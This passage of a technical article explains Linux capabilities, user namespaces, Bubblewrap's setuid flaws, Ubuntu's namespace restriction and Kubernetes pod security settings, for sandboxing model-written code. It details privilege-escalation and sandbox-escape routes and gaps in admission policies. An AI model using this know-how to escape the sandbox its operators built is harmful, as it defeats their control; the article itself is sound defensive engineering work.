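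Spengler marked most of these routes as generally applicable and a few as dependent on the machine's setup. He also listed the nine services on his own system that needed any capability after starting up, including the SSH, web and mail servers. Each needed at least one of the 19 capabilities, so dropping the unnecessary ones had not brought any of these services below the level of root. He added, however, that the privileged part of a service might not be the part exposed to the network.

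Ten of the 14 capabilities in Docker's default set are on Spengler's list, but his argument concerns ordinary machines. He expressly set aside process namespaces, security modules and other forms of containment. CAP_CHOWN, for example, lets a user take ownership of /etc/shadow, which in a container is the container's own copy. CAP_MKNOD lets a process create a device file for the host's disk, but the device control group can still block access to it. Many of the 19 capabilities on his list therefore lead to root within the container, with only the capabilities the bounding set allows. Controlling the host requires something more.

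Of the capabilities equivalent to root, CAP_SYS_MODULE depends on the fewest other conditions. A process that holds it can load code into the kernel, which every container on the host shares, and namespaces don't restrict code that runs in the kernel. The capability is therefore equivalent to root on the whole host unless a seccomp filter blocks the system calls that load modules, the kernel accepts only signed modules, or the process holds the capability only within a user namespace.

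With CAP_SYS_PTRACE, a process can read and change the memory of other users' processes. Spengler's route to root was to take over a process that already had the missing capabilities. A container with its own process namespace can see only its own processes, which normally have no capabilities outside the container's bounding set. If the operator shares the host's process namespace with the container, the process can also target services that run as root on the host, and the capability can be equivalent to root on the host.

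CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a process ignore read permissions. Spengler argued that on an ordinary machine this exposes the password data and root's SSH keys. One of Kerrisk's readers replied that /etc/shadow might contain only the hash of a password that works only at the physical console. In a container, the process sees the container's own files, and stealing them often gains an attacker little. But the capability also permits a system call that opens a file by an internal identifier instead of a path. Mount namespaces restrict access by path, so a process that can see one directory of a host filesystem may be able to use this call to read other files on it. The host is at risk only if the container shares a filesystem with it, the system call filter permits the call, and the process holds the capability in the host's initial user namespace.

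Spengler did not include CAP_NET_ADMIN among the 19. It controls firewalls, routes and network interfaces, and he thought it would very likely lead to root in practice because its holder could redirect traffic to a false service and collect passwords. In a container, it controls only the container's own network unless the container shares the host's network namespace, in which case it controls the host's network. A fault in kernels released between August 2009 and March 2011 made the capability much more powerful than its description suggested, because it also let the holder load any module from the standard directories, though not the attacker's own modules.

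### How a user namespace works

A user namespace changes the reach of every capability at once. A process inside one can be root there and an ordinary user outside. Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* describes how the process gets into that position:

1. The process asks the kernel for a new user namespace. Since Linux 3.8 this has required no capability.
2. The kernel gives it every capability in the new namespace and none in the old one, even if root made the request.
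3. The process, or a more privileged one outside, writes a table that maps user IDs inside the namespace to user IDs outside it. The kernel accepts this table only once. A similar table maps group IDs.
4. The process executes a program, and the kernel recalculates its capabilities in the usual way. If its user ID inside the namespace is 0, it keeps them. Otherwise it normally loses them all.

Between steps 2 and 3, the process has a full set of capabilities but no mapped user ID. Kerrisk (2023), in *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces*, shows this with a program started by user 1000, which reports its user ID as 65534, the kernel's placeholder for any ID that has no mapping.

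Each line of the mapping table has three numbers: the first ID inside, the first ID outside and how many consecutive IDs to map. Container software running as root might write this line:

```
0   100000   65536
```

User ID 0 in the container is then 100000 on the host, and user 1000 in the container is 101000. The host's root, ID 0, has no counterpart in the container. An ordinary user who creates a namespace without help from a privileged program can map only one ID, their own. User 1000 can be root in that namespace, but their processes still run as user 1000 on the host.

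To check file permissions, the kernel translates the process's IDs and the file's IDs back to their host values and compares those. Container root in the example therefore gets the access the host gives user 100000. If the operator shares a directory that belongs to the host's root, container root has only an ordinary user's access to it. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE doesn't change this, because inside a user namespace the kernel applies it only to files whose user and group IDs are both mapped into that namespace.

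The same ID mapping applies to setuid programs. If user 100000 on the host owns the container's image files, a setuid-root program among them raises the caller to ID 0 in the container, which the host still treats as 100000. If the host's real root owns the program, that owner has no mapping in the container, so the kernel silently ignores the setuid bit and runs the program under the caller's existing ID.

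It can be reasonable to give the creator of a user namespace every capability in that namespace. The kernel reserves some operations, such as chroot, for root partly because a caller could use them to make a setuid-root program misuse its privileges. Inside a user namespace, misusing a setuid program this way can give the caller no more than root in that namespace, which the caller already has.

The limits on execve don't prevent any of this. Neither an empty bounding set nor no_new_privs stops a process from creating a new user namespace. An operator who has set both for an agent's tool sandbox may still find the agent's code holding CAP_SYS_ADMIN in a namespace of its own. To prevent that, the operator needs a seccomp filter or system setting that blocks the creation of user namespaces.

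### Which namespace the kernel checks

A capability is valid in a particular user namespace and in any namespaces nested inside it. Every other kind of namespace, such as a mount or network namespace, belongs to the user namespace in which its creator was running. When a process tries to change something that one of these namespaces governs, the kernel checks whether the process has the capability in the user namespace that owns that namespace. Some operations affect the whole machine and are not governed by any of these namespaces, so the process must have the capability in the initial user namespace, the one that exists when Linux starts.

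Mounting gives an example of each kind of check. Suppose user 1000 creates a user namespace and a mount namespace together, and so holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns the mount namespace. The user can mount a tmpfs, a temporary filesystem held in memory, because only processes in the new mount namespace will see it. The user cannot mount a filesystem stored on a disk, even with the same system call and capability, because the kernel accepts that request only from a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the initial namespace. The user also cannot load a kernel module, set the clock or create a device file.

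If the user had created only a user namespace, even the tmpfs mount would fail. The process would still be in its old mount namespace, which belongs to the initial user namespace, where user 1000 has no capabilities.

CAP_SYS_ADMIN has the same name in the initial user namespace and in a child user namespace, and it sets the same bit in the hexadecimal number that Linux displays. A Docker container without user-ID remapping runs in the initial user namespace, so if an operator adds CAP_SYS_ADMIN to it, the capability applies to the whole machine. A container in its own user namespace can have the same capability sets and be unable to mount a disk, because its capabilities are valid only in that namespace.

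### Safer containers, more exposed kernels

When an operator remaps a container's user IDs, root in the container loses its special access to the host's files, and its capabilities no longer apply to operations that affect the whole machine. User namespaces also let a program such as a web browser or desktop application launcher set up the namespaces for its sandbox as an ordinary user, without a setuid-root helper that might have a flaw.

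Kernel code that once ran only at root's request now runs for any user who creates a user namespace. Linux 3.8 allowed a namespace's root to mount /proc and /sys, later versions added tmpfs and BPF's filesystem, and Linux 5.11 added overlayfs, which combines several directories into one. An ordinary user may now be able to trigger a bug in the code for any of these. An attacker who exploits such a bug to run code in the kernel can ignore the ID mapping, because the kernel enforces it.

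The rules for user namespaces have also contained mistakes. Unix lets a file's owner give a group fewer permissions than everyone else, which shuts that group's members out. This worked because only a privileged process could leave a group. With user namespaces, anyone could become privileged, leave the group and open the file. Linux 3.19 introduced a control to prevent this. Before Linux 5.12, a root process without CAP_SETFCAP could also use a namespace to create a file whose capabilities took effect outside it.

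In *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (2023), Ijlal Loutfi of Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, argued for restricting user namespaces. She wrote that the risk would remain even if user namespaces had no bugs, because a bug in any privileged interface they expose is enough. She cited a Google report in which 44% of the exploits required user namespaces. Those exploits came from researchers competing for rewards, so the percentage shows that skilled attackers found user namespaces useful but doesn't measure how often criminals use them.

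### Bubblewrap's two modes

Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that starts a program in a sandbox. Unlike Docker, it is meant for unprivileged users. It creates an empty mount namespace and adds only the directories that the caller chooses. It can also hide the network and other processes. This setup requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN in some user namespace, and for years Bubblewrap could get it in two ways.

In Bubblewrap's older mode, its executable, bwrap, is a setuid-root program. Bubblewrap's *README.md* calls this a setuid implementation of a subset of user namespaces. bwrap keeps a few capabilities, including CAP_SYS_ADMIN, to set up the sandbox, but accesses files under the caller's user ID. It also sets no_new_privs, so the sandboxed program can't use setuid programs to escape.

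The subset leaves out control of the kernel's firewall, so bubblewrap didn't expose the code involved in CVE-2016-3135. The README cites this 2016 vulnerability, which let a local user become root through user namespaces and the firewall code. Bubblewrap's developers also argued that a small setuid program is easier to audit, and version 0.11.0 had only 4,541 lines of C. An administrator could forbid ordinary users to create namespaces, which makes some attacks on the kernel harder, and still let them run sandboxes with bubblewrap.

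In its newer mode, bwrap is an ordinary program that creates a user namespace, so a flaw in it gives an attacker no privilege that the caller didn't already have. This mode works only if the kernel lets ordinary users create user namespaces. According to Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements*, some features are available only in this mode, and the Flatpak package of the Chromium browser doesn't work with a setuid bwrap.

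The developers eventually decided against setuid. In *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163*, McVittie (2026) announced a flaw in versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 that mattered only in setuid mode. The caller could use ptrace to take control of the unprivileged part of bubblewrap's setup, then request privileged operations that the setuid version was supposed to refuse, including overlay mounts. Two earlier flaws, from 2016 and 2020, also mattered only in setuid mode. Debian had stopped installing bwrap as setuid root in version 11 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux in version 8, so most systems were not vulnerable.

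Debian's Bubblewrap package began refusing to run as setuid root in May 2026 (McVittie, 2026). In August, Bubblewrap 0.12.0 removed the option to build a setuid version. The release also fixed a flaw that affected Bubblewrap with or without setuid. If Bubblewrap set up a sandbox from files that an attacker controlled, a misleading link could make it create files on the host. McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*, explained that Bubblewrap created these files under the ID of the user who launched it, which is generally not root. An attacker could therefore escape the sandbox, but would gain only that user's access to the host. The fix was too complex for the developers to backport to versions that support setuid.

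McVittie dropped setuid mode on the grounds that its risks were no longer worth taking, since essentially all modern distributions allow unprivileged user namespaces. This is convincing for a machine that allows them, because it is already exposed to the kernel risk and a setuid helper only adds another. It is less so for an administrator who has deliberately turned user namespaces off. Debian used to advise such an administrator to make bwrap setuid root. With version 0.12.0, the administrator must either allow user namespaces or give up Bubblewrap.

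### Ubuntu's restriction

Linux distributions could already turn off unprivileged user namespaces, but only for the whole machine, which broke browsers, desktop software and container tools. Canonical wanted to control them program by program, so Ubuntu 23.10 introduced an initially optional restriction that let an ordinary user's program create a user namespace only if its AppArmor profile allowed it. In Ubuntu 24.04, a program without a suitable profile can create the namespace but can't use any capabilities in it, which makes the namespace useless for most sandboxes.

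Writing a complete AppArmor profile for every affected application would have taken too long. Canonical therefore supplied minimal profiles, which permit user namespaces and leave the application otherwise unrestricted. AppArmor recognises an application by its location, so Chrome's profile applies only to the copy in Chrome's usual directory. Loutfi acknowledged that the set of profiles might never be complete, and that a program could fail if it had no profile or was installed elsewhere.

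By June 2024, some applications had lost features and others would not start, OMG! Ubuntu (2024) reported. One of these was Wike, a Wikipedia reader, which failed with an error from bwrap. The restriction later affected Canonical's own software too. According to Launchpad's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd*, in September 2025 the restriction stopped bwrap from working on test versions of Ubuntu's live desktop, which people can try without installing, and the developers turned it off there.

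Bubblewrap is hard to accommodate in this kind of policy because its purpose is to run other programs. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* explains that Ubuntu's developers didn't at first plan to exempt Bubblewrap or unshare, a standard command for creating namespaces, because both can start any program in a new user namespace, and malware could start itself through them. But refusing the exemption breaks every application that uses Bubblewrap to protect itself. One example in Debian's documentation is a library that decodes images in a sandbox so that a malicious image can't attack the rest of the system.

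The security company Qualys later found three ways around the restriction. Canonical replied in Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* that these were limitations of an extra defence, not vulnerabilities. It argued that root in a user namespace is "fictitious", since the kernel still checks access against the real user's permissions, and that a bypass gives an attacker only what most other distributions allow by default. This fairly answers the charge that Ubuntu had become less secure than its competitors. But Canonical introduced the restriction because root in a user namespace can reach bugs in the kernel, and a program that bypasses it can reach them again.

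Canonical acknowledged these limits. It said the restriction doesn't stop kernel exploits directly, and it saw no way to remove the risk completely without disabling or restricting the feature. It maintained that the restriction still benefits a program that has a proper AppArmor profile, or one that has no flaw letting an attacker break out to a general-purpose shell. It also described a special bwrap profile for administrators who know AppArmor well.

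Developers of container software have objected to a stricter form of the restriction, which prevents an unconfined program from switching to a more permissive profile. In *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, a 2026 thread on the Linux Containers forum, one participant wrote that the setting breaks nearly every container manager that combines user namespaces with AppArmor's own namespaces. Other distributions leave the setting off by default, and LXD, Canonical's own container manager, turns it off at startup. Another participant complained that running containers therefore meant accepting less security for the whole server. On the AppArmor side, Launchpad's *Comment 5 for bug 2063976* answered that the number of exploit chains involving user namespaces had forced developers to start locking them down. It added that SELinux had also gained some control over user namespaces, although its policies did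 not yet use it.

An operator who runs an agent's code on a server can avoid part of this dispute. If a service running as root creates all the sandboxes, ordinary users don't need to create namespaces, and the operator can forbid it. On Debian and Ubuntu, the setting kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone can block ordinary users but not root, whereas setting user.max_user_namespaces to 0 blocks both. Bubblewrap's launcher needs a user namespace, but the code inside the sandbox usually doesn't need to create more, so the operator can give Bubblewrap a seccomp filter that prevents it. Some programs will then fail, including browsers that use user namespaces to build their own sandbox, so an agent that has to run a browser may need an exception.

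## How do container policies limit setuid and capabilities?

Operators usually limit setuid and capabilities with a few lines of configuration. The container software then makes the system calls that shrink the bounding set or turn on no_new_privs, just before it starts the container's first program. Many organisations add an admission policy, which accepts or rejects a container's declared settings before the container starts. Both the settings and the policy can fail unnoticed, because a setting may do less than its name suggests and a policy may overlook one of the places where a user can write that setting.

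### From a pod specification to the kernel

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. Containers in a pod share a network address and can share storage. A user writes a specification for a pod and sends it to the API server, the cluster's central service. On each machine, or node, a program called the kubelet reads the specifications of the pods assigned to that node and calls a container runtime, such as containerd or CRI-O, to start their containers.

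The security context is the part of the specification that controls privilege. This one would suit a container that runs an agent's commands:

```yaml
securityContext:
  runAsUser: 1000
  allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
  capabilities:
    drop: ["ALL"]
```

The runtime translates it into a file called config.json. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), which develops standards for containers, defines the fields of this file so that different runtimes can read it in the same way. Shortened, the result looks like this:

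```json
"process": {
  "user": { "uid": 1000 },
  "noNewPrivileges": true,
  "capabilities": {
    "bounding": [], "permitted": [], "effective": [],
    "inheritable": [], "ambient": []
  }
}
```

The Kubernetes setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` becomes `noNewPrivileges: true` in the OCI `config.json` file. The file has no drop list because it lists only the capabilities to grant.

A lower-level program, usually runc, reads the file and prepares the process:

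1. It sets the no_new_privs flag if noNewPrivileges is true.
2. It removes every capability that the file doesn't list from the bounding set.
3. It switches to the configured user ID, keeping its permitted capabilities for the moment.
4. It sets the other four capability sets to the values in the file.
5. It calls execve to start the container's program.

The documentation of runc's *package capabilities* lists steps 2 and 4 as separate functions. Runc has to shrink the bounding set before step 4 because this requires CAP_SETPCAP, which step 4 may remove. Runc also installs the seccomp filter during this preparation, and if noNewPrivileges is false, it must do so while it still has CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

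Runc ignores any capability name it doesn't recognise and prints a warning, according to a copy of its source code that Google hosts. Since the container's configuration file only grants capabilities, an ignored name leaves the container with less privilege than intended.

One of runc's tests starts a container with an empty capabilities entry and confirms that all five capability sets are empty. It then uses runc's exec command to start another program in the same container with two capabilities, which appear in the program's bounding, permitted and effective sets. The limits in config.json therefore don't bind everything that later runs in the container, because someone who controls the runtime on the host can start a more privileged process inside it.

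An OCI file can also omit noNewPrivileges, as does a sandbox configuration in the source code of Google's Go programming language, which starts its program as root with three capabilities. Setuid-root programs can still run there, but they would gain very little, since the process is already root and the bounding set holds only those three capabilities.

Docker produces the same kind of file from command-line options:

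| Purpose | Kubernetes | Docker | OCI file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the user | `runAsUser: 1000` | `--user 1000` | `process.user.uid` |
| Remove capabilities | `capabilities.drop` | `--cap-drop` | Left out of the lists |
| Add capabilities | `capabilities.add` | `--cap-add` | Included in the lists |
| Turn on no_new_privs | `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | `noNewPrivileges: true` |
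| Remove most restrictions | `privileged: true` | `--privileged` | All capabilities, plus changes to devices, mounts and filters |

Docker has offered the no_new_privs option since version 1.11, according to Kubernetes' *No New Privileges*, the design document for allowPrivilegeEscalation.

### Which capabilities a container gets

For a container that isn't privileged, a short formula gives the capabilities in its bounding set:

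```
granted = (runtime default minus drop) OR add
```

The container runtime, not Kubernetes, sets the default capabilities. In an article on *Kubernetes securityContext*, for example, a pod ran as root with a long list of capabilities although its specification added none. Dropping CAP_MKNOD removed only that capability from the list. The same specification can therefore produce different sets on nodes with different runtimes, unless it drops ALL, which leaves the container with only the capabilities the specification adds.

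Most policies work by restricting the two lists in the specification. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels. Privileged has no restrictions. Baseline is meant to be easy to adopt while preventing known privilege escalations, and Restricted follows current advice for hardening pods, at some cost in compatibility. For capabilities, the last two come down to this:

```
Baseline:    add may contain only the 13 permitted capabilities
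Restricted:  drop must contain ALL
             add may contain only NET_BIND_SERVICE
```

Kubernetes writes capability names without the CAP_ prefix. Baseline lets containers add 13 capabilities, which are Docker's 14 defaults without CAP_NET_RAW. It doesn't require containers to drop any, so a container keeps CAP_NET_RAW if the runtime grants it by default. But if a container drops ALL and then adds NET_RAW back, its pod is rejected, even though the container would have fewer capabilities than one that keeps the defaults.

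Under Restricted, the formula leaves either an empty set or CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE alone, whatever the runtime's default.

### The rules of Baseline and Restricted

Capabilities are only one of the things the standards check. The full rules for Linux pods are:

| Setting | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| `privileged` | Unset or false | Same |
| `capabilities.add` | The 13 permitted capabilities | NET_BIND_SERVICE only |
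| `capabilities.drop` | No rule | Must include ALL |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation` | No rule | Must be false |
| `runAsNonRoot` | No rule | Must be true |
| `runAsUser` | No rule | Unset or nonzero |
| Seccomp profile | Unset, RuntimeDefault or Localhost | RuntimeDefault or Localhost |
| AppArmor profile | Unset, RuntimeDefault or Localhost | Same |
| SELinux | Type unset or one of four container types, no custom user or role | Same |
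| Host's network, process or IPC namespace | Not allowed | Same |
| Volumes | No hostPath | Eight listed types only |
| Host ports | None, or a known list | Same |
| `procMount` | Unset or Default | Same |
| Kernel settings (sysctls) | Ten listed as safe | Same |
| Host field in probes and lifecycle hooks | Unset or empty | Same |

A hostPath volume mounts a directory from the node's filesystem into the container. The Restricted policy allows only eight volume types: configMap, csi, downwardAPI, emptyDir, ephemeral, persistentVolumeClaim, projected and secret. RuntimeDefault means the container runtime's own seccomp or AppArmor profile, while Localhost means a profile that the administrator has installed on the node.

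Baseline allows setuid execution. A process running as user 1000 in a Baseline pod can execute a setuid-root program and receive the runtime's default capabilities, as in the Docker example earlier. Baseline mainly prevents escalations that reach the node, such as by sharing its namespaces or adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN. It has no rule against an ordinary user becoming root inside the container. Only the Restricted level requires allowPrivilegeEscalation to be false.

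### Settings that mislead

Kubernetes permits privilege escalation when a specification omits allowPrivilegeEscalation. It does not turn on no_new_privs by default, although the design document proposed doing so in some cases. In *Stop worrying about 'allowPrivilegeEscalation'* (christophetd), a test program with the setuid bit becomes root in a default pod. With the field set to false, the program's calls to change its user ID fail.

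In the post, christophetd argues that people overrate the field. He calls it a hardening option, says that leaving escalation on won't by itself get anyone hacked, and thinks an operator who hasn't turned it off is "probably fine". The confusion he complains of is common. For example, Nirmata's *Disallow Privilege Escalation* lists root access on the host among the risks of setting the field to true, but its explanation describes a privileged container, which is a different setting. Setting the field to true doesn't add any capabilities to the container's bounding set.

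After heated comments, christophetd added a note saying that disabling privilege escalation is valuable and shouldn't be ignored. His argument is stronger for an inference server than for a tool sandbox, where unreviewed code may need only a flawed setuid program to become root in the container.

According to *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container*, allowPrivilegeEscalation is always true if the container is privileged or has CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Under the design, the API server would reject a specification that set it to false for such a container. A user who adds CAP_SYS_ADMIN so that a tool can mount filesystems therefore also loses the protection against setuid programs.

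A capability added to a container that runs as an ordinary user may have no visible effect, as the earlier CAP_NET_ADMIN example showed. The OCI file has an ambient set that would solve this, but the security context has only an add list and a drop list, so users can't fill the ambient set themselves.

This makes CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, the one capability that Restricted allows, hard to use. Restricted normally requires an ordinary user and always requires no_new_privs, which prevents later programs from gaining the capability from their files. The capability then works only if the runtime makes it ambient, or if the container's first program has it as a file capability and the runtime keeps the permitted set full until that program starts. Listening on a port above 1023 is usually simpler. Another option is to lower net.ipv4.ip_unprivileged_port_start, one of the ten safe kernel settings,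 which sets the first port number that an ordinary user can open.

A policy can also miss part of the pod. Besides its ordinary containers, a pod can have init containers, which run before them and usually do some setup, and ephemeral containers, which an operator adds to a running pod for debugging. Each kind has its own list in the specification and its own security contexts. The Pod Security Standards cover all three lists, but other published rules do not:

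- Spectral's *Do not generally permit containers with allowPrivilegeEscalation* checks ordinary and init containers, and only for an explicit true. A pod that leaves the field unset passes, although its default is also to allow escalation.
- Datadog's *Containers with sys admin capabilities* describes a check for CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the same two lists, without mentioning ephemeral containers.

The fields for capabilities, seccomp and privilege escalation apply only to Linux, so Restricted skips those checks if a pod declares its operating system as Windows. Kubelets older than version 1.24 don't enforce that declaration. If a cluster still has nodes running these older kubelets, Kubernetes recommends pinning Restricted to a version before 1.25, which introduced this exception.

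### A pod that runs an agent's code

Suppose a team writes this specification for a code-execution tool. An init container fetches the files for a job, and the main container runs code that a model wrote. The team added CAP_SYS_ADMIN because the tool used to mount a separate file tree for each job.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: code-runner
spec:
  initContainers:
  - name: fetch
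    image: registry.example/fetch:1
    volumeMounts:
    - name: jobs
      mountPath: /jobs
  containers:
  - name: runner
    image: registry.example/runner:1
    securityContext:
      runAsUser: 1000
      capabilities:
        add: ["SYS_ADMIN"]
    volumeMounts:
    - name: jobs
      mountPath: /jobs
  volumes:
  - name: jobs
    hostPath:
      path: /srv/jobs
```

The names, images and mount paths don't matter to either standard. The other lines, and the missing ones, do:

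| Part of the specification | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| fetch has no security context | Accepts | Rejects: four required settings are missing |
| runner has `runAsUser: 1000` | Accepts | Accepts this line, but also requires `runAsNonRoot: true` |
| runner adds SYS_ADMIN | Rejects | Rejects |
| runner drops nothing | Accepts | Rejects |
| runner leaves `allowPrivilegeEscalation` unset | Accepts | Rejects |
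| runner has no seccomp profile | Accepts | Rejects |
| jobs is a hostPath volume | Rejects | Rejects |

To meet Baseline, the team only needs to remove CAP_SYS_ADMIN and replace the hostPath volume with an emptyDir, a temporary directory that Kubernetes creates for the pod. After these changes, the tool can no longer mount file trees as it did before, so the team might give each job its own pod.

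The model's code now runs as user 1000 with no permitted capabilities, but it can still become root, with the runtime's default capabilities, by running any setuid-root program in the image. The init container may already run as root, because the image determines its user.

Restricted accepts this version:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: code-runner
spec:
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
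    runAsUser: 1000
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  initContainers:
  - name: fetch
    image: registry.example/fetch:1
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    volumeMounts:
    - name: jobs
      mountPath: /jobs
  containers:
  - name: runner
    image: registry.example/runner:1
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
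      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    volumeMounts:
    - name: jobs
      mountPath: /jobs
  volumes:
  - name: jobs
    emptyDir: {}
```

The team can set the user and seccomp profile once at the top level, and these settings apply to every container that doesn't override them. The capability and no_new_privs settings exist only for individual containers, so the team has to repeat them in each one. Each container's process starts as user 1000 with an empty capability bounding set and no_new_privs on, so a setuid-root program also runs as user 1000.

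The Restricted standard doesn't limit which network addresses a pod's code can reach or require the container's system files to be read-only. It also allows the access token that Kubernetes mounts in pods by default, which lets a program identify itself to the API server. A code-execution tool rarely needs this token, and the team can leave it out by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false`.

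### Ways of writing and enforcing the rules

The Pod Security Standards are definitions that a cluster needs software to enforce. Kubernetes has a built-in controller for this, Pod Security Admission, which an administrator configures with labels on a namespace (a named section of the cluster, unrelated to the kernel's namespaces). Labels set the level to enforce and can pin it to a particular Kubernetes version. Other labels tell the controller only to warn users or record violations, so an administrator can see which pods would fail before rejecting any.

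Pod Security Admission can apply only the three levels, so it can't allow one extra capability or require a read-only filesystem. The Kubernetes project declined to define a level between Baseline and Privileged, reasoning that the extra privileges needed there vary by application. A cluster administrator can exempt certain users, namespaces or runtime classes (which select how a pod runs). Otherwise, a pod that needs one exception must go in a namespace with a looser level, which then applies to every other pod there. Anyone who can edit a namespace's labels can also loosen its level.

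ValidatingAdmissionPolicy is also built in, but lets administrators write their own conditions in CEL, a small expression language. This expression requires every container to turn escalation off:

```
(object.spec.containers
  + object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])
  + object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([])
).all(c,
  c.?securityContext.?allowPrivilegeEscalation.orValue(true) == false)
```

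It joins the three lists, treats a missing list as empty and treats an unset field as true. That avoids both gaps in Spectral's rule, provided the policy also applies to requests that add ephemeral containers. Kubernetes handles those requests under a separate resource name, pods/ephemeralcontainers, so a policy that matches only pods doesn't check them.

CEL can also combine settings, for example to allow CAP_SYS_ADMIN only in pods that have their own user namespace. The administrator applies a policy through a binding, which can select certain Kubernetes namespaces. To grant exceptions, the administrator can narrow the binding or add a condition.

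Many clusters instead use a separate policy program through an admission webhook: the API server sends the program each request and waits for an answer. Gatekeeper, the Kubernetes version of Open Policy Agent, uses policies written in Rego. Kyverno's policies are Kubernetes objects written in YAML, like the pod specifications above, and can contain CEL. Giant Swarm's *Security policy enforcement* describes a commercial platform that enforces the Pod Security Standards with Kyverno. Both programs can compare a pod with other objects in the cluster, and Kyverno can check an image's signature. The drawback is that the API server depends on another service. If that service doesn't answer, the API server either rejects the request or lets it through unchecked, depending on the configuration.

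OpenShift, Red Hat's distribution of Kubernetes, restricts pods with security context constraints. Each constraint lists the allowed values for certain security settings, including which capabilities a container may add and which it must drop. A user or a service account (the identity a pod runs under) may use only the constraints that an administrator has granted it. OpenShift chooses one that fits the pod and can fill in missing values, such as a user ID from a range reserved for the namespace. An administrator makes an exception by granting a service account a looser constraint. If that account is the namespace's default, the exception covers every pod in the namespace that doesn't name another account.

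Kubernetes used to have a similar mechanism. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Policies* lists fields for capabilities to add by default, to drop and to allow, and one for the default value of `allowPrivilegeEscalation`. Kubernetes deprecated the mechanism in 2021 in favour of Pod Security Admission, which never changes a pod.

| System | What rules can express | Can it change a pod? | How to grant an exception |
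|---|---|---|---|
| Pod Security Admission | One of three fixed levels | No | Choose another level for the namespace, or exempt a user, namespace or runtime class |
| ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | Conditions in CEL | No | Narrow the binding or add a condition |
| Gatekeeper | Conditions in Rego | Yes | Exclude namespaces or labels from the rule |
| Kyverno | Patterns or CEL, and checks on image signatures | Yes | Create an exception object for particular pods and rules |
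| OpenShift constraints | Allowed and default values for fixed fields | Yes | Grant a service account another constraint |

A policy that changes pods can spare users much of the repetition in the example by adding `drop: ["ALL"]` to every container before Pod Security Admission checks the pod. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has been able to do this without a webhook, through a stable feature called MutatingAdmissionPolicy, as Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending April 19, 2026* (2026) reports.

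Pod Security Admission is the obvious choice for a cluster that needs only the standard rules, because it covers all three container lists and doesn't require administrators to write code, which could contain mistakes. CEL works well for a few local rules. A separate policy program is worthwhile when a cluster needs many narrow exceptions, because exempting one pod is safer than loosening the level for a whole namespace.

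A sufficiently powerful administrator, or an attacker with the administrator's credentials, can delete any of these policies that exist only as objects in the cluster. A beta feature in Kubernetes 1.37, the latest release, lets the API server load webhook settings and CEL policies from files on its own disk. Policies loaded this way apply from the moment the server starts and can prevent changes to the policies stored in the cluster (Sharma, Tineo and colleagues, 2026, *Kubernetes v1.37*). According to Cloud Native Now's *Kubernetes v1.37 Enhances Dynamic Resource Allocation*, the feature closes a window in which someone with administrative permissions could bypass compliance checks.

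An admission policy checks only requests to the API server. Someone who can place a pod specification in the kubelet's directory on a node, or send commands to the node's container runtime, can start a container without that check.

### Setuid files in images and on volumes

Some containers can't use no_new_privs, perhaps because they need sudo or CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The operator can still remove the setuid programs that the application doesn't use. This line in an image's build file clears the setuid and setgid bits from every file:

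```
RUN find / -xdev -type f -perm /6000 -exec chmod a-s {} +
```

File capabilities need a separate search because they aren't part of the mode bits. Removing both the setuid bits and the file capabilities leaves an ordinary user in the container with no privileged program in the image to attack. A process that already runs as root can set the bits again, so removal works best with a non-root user. With `runAsNonRoot: true`, the kubelet refuses to start a container whose user ID would be 0.

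Removing setuid programs from a container's image doesn't remove them from its volumes. An init container running as root, or another pod that shares the same storage, could leave a setuid-root program on a volume. Linux can mount a filesystem with the nosuid option, which makes execve ignore setuid bits and file capabilities on it. Kubernetes lets administrators set mount options on persistent volumes, but these don't reliably reach the container. Kubernetes' *KEP-5855*, the design for a replacement, explains that runc and similar programs mount the volume again inside the container using only the options in the OCI configuration file, so the original nosuid option is lost.

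Kubernetes 1.37 introduced bindMountOptions, a field that puts nosuid into the OCI file. Kubernetes' *Set Bind Mount Options on Volume Mounts* gives an example for a temporary directory:

```yaml
volumeMounts:
- name: tmp-volume
  mountPath: /tmp
  bindMountOptions: ["noexec", "nosuid"]
```

Noexec prevents any file on the volume from running, so it may be too strict for a tool that compiles programs. Two containers can mount the same volume with different options, so a compiler's container could leave noexec out.

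The feature is in alpha and off by default, and as of September 2026 neither containerd nor CRI-O had released support for it. Kubernetes tested it with custom-built software and plans a beta for version 1.38, which Cloud Native Now expects by the end of the year. If the feature is on but the runtime doesn't support it, the kubelet rejects the pod. If the feature is off, as it is in an ordinary 1.37 cluster, the API server removes the field and the pod starts without nosuid, so users who copy the example should check the mount options inside the running container.

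### User namespaces in Kubernetes

A pod gets its own user namespace when its specification sets `hostUsers: false`. The feature became generally available in Kubernetes 1.36, in April 2026, ten years after the first proposal (Kubernetes, 2026). It remains optional for each pod.

According to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*, the kubelet gives each pod with its own user namespace a range of host user IDs (65,536 by default) that doesn't overlap with that of any other such pod on the node. A process that escapes from one pod therefore has a user ID that doesn't own the host's files or another pod's processes.

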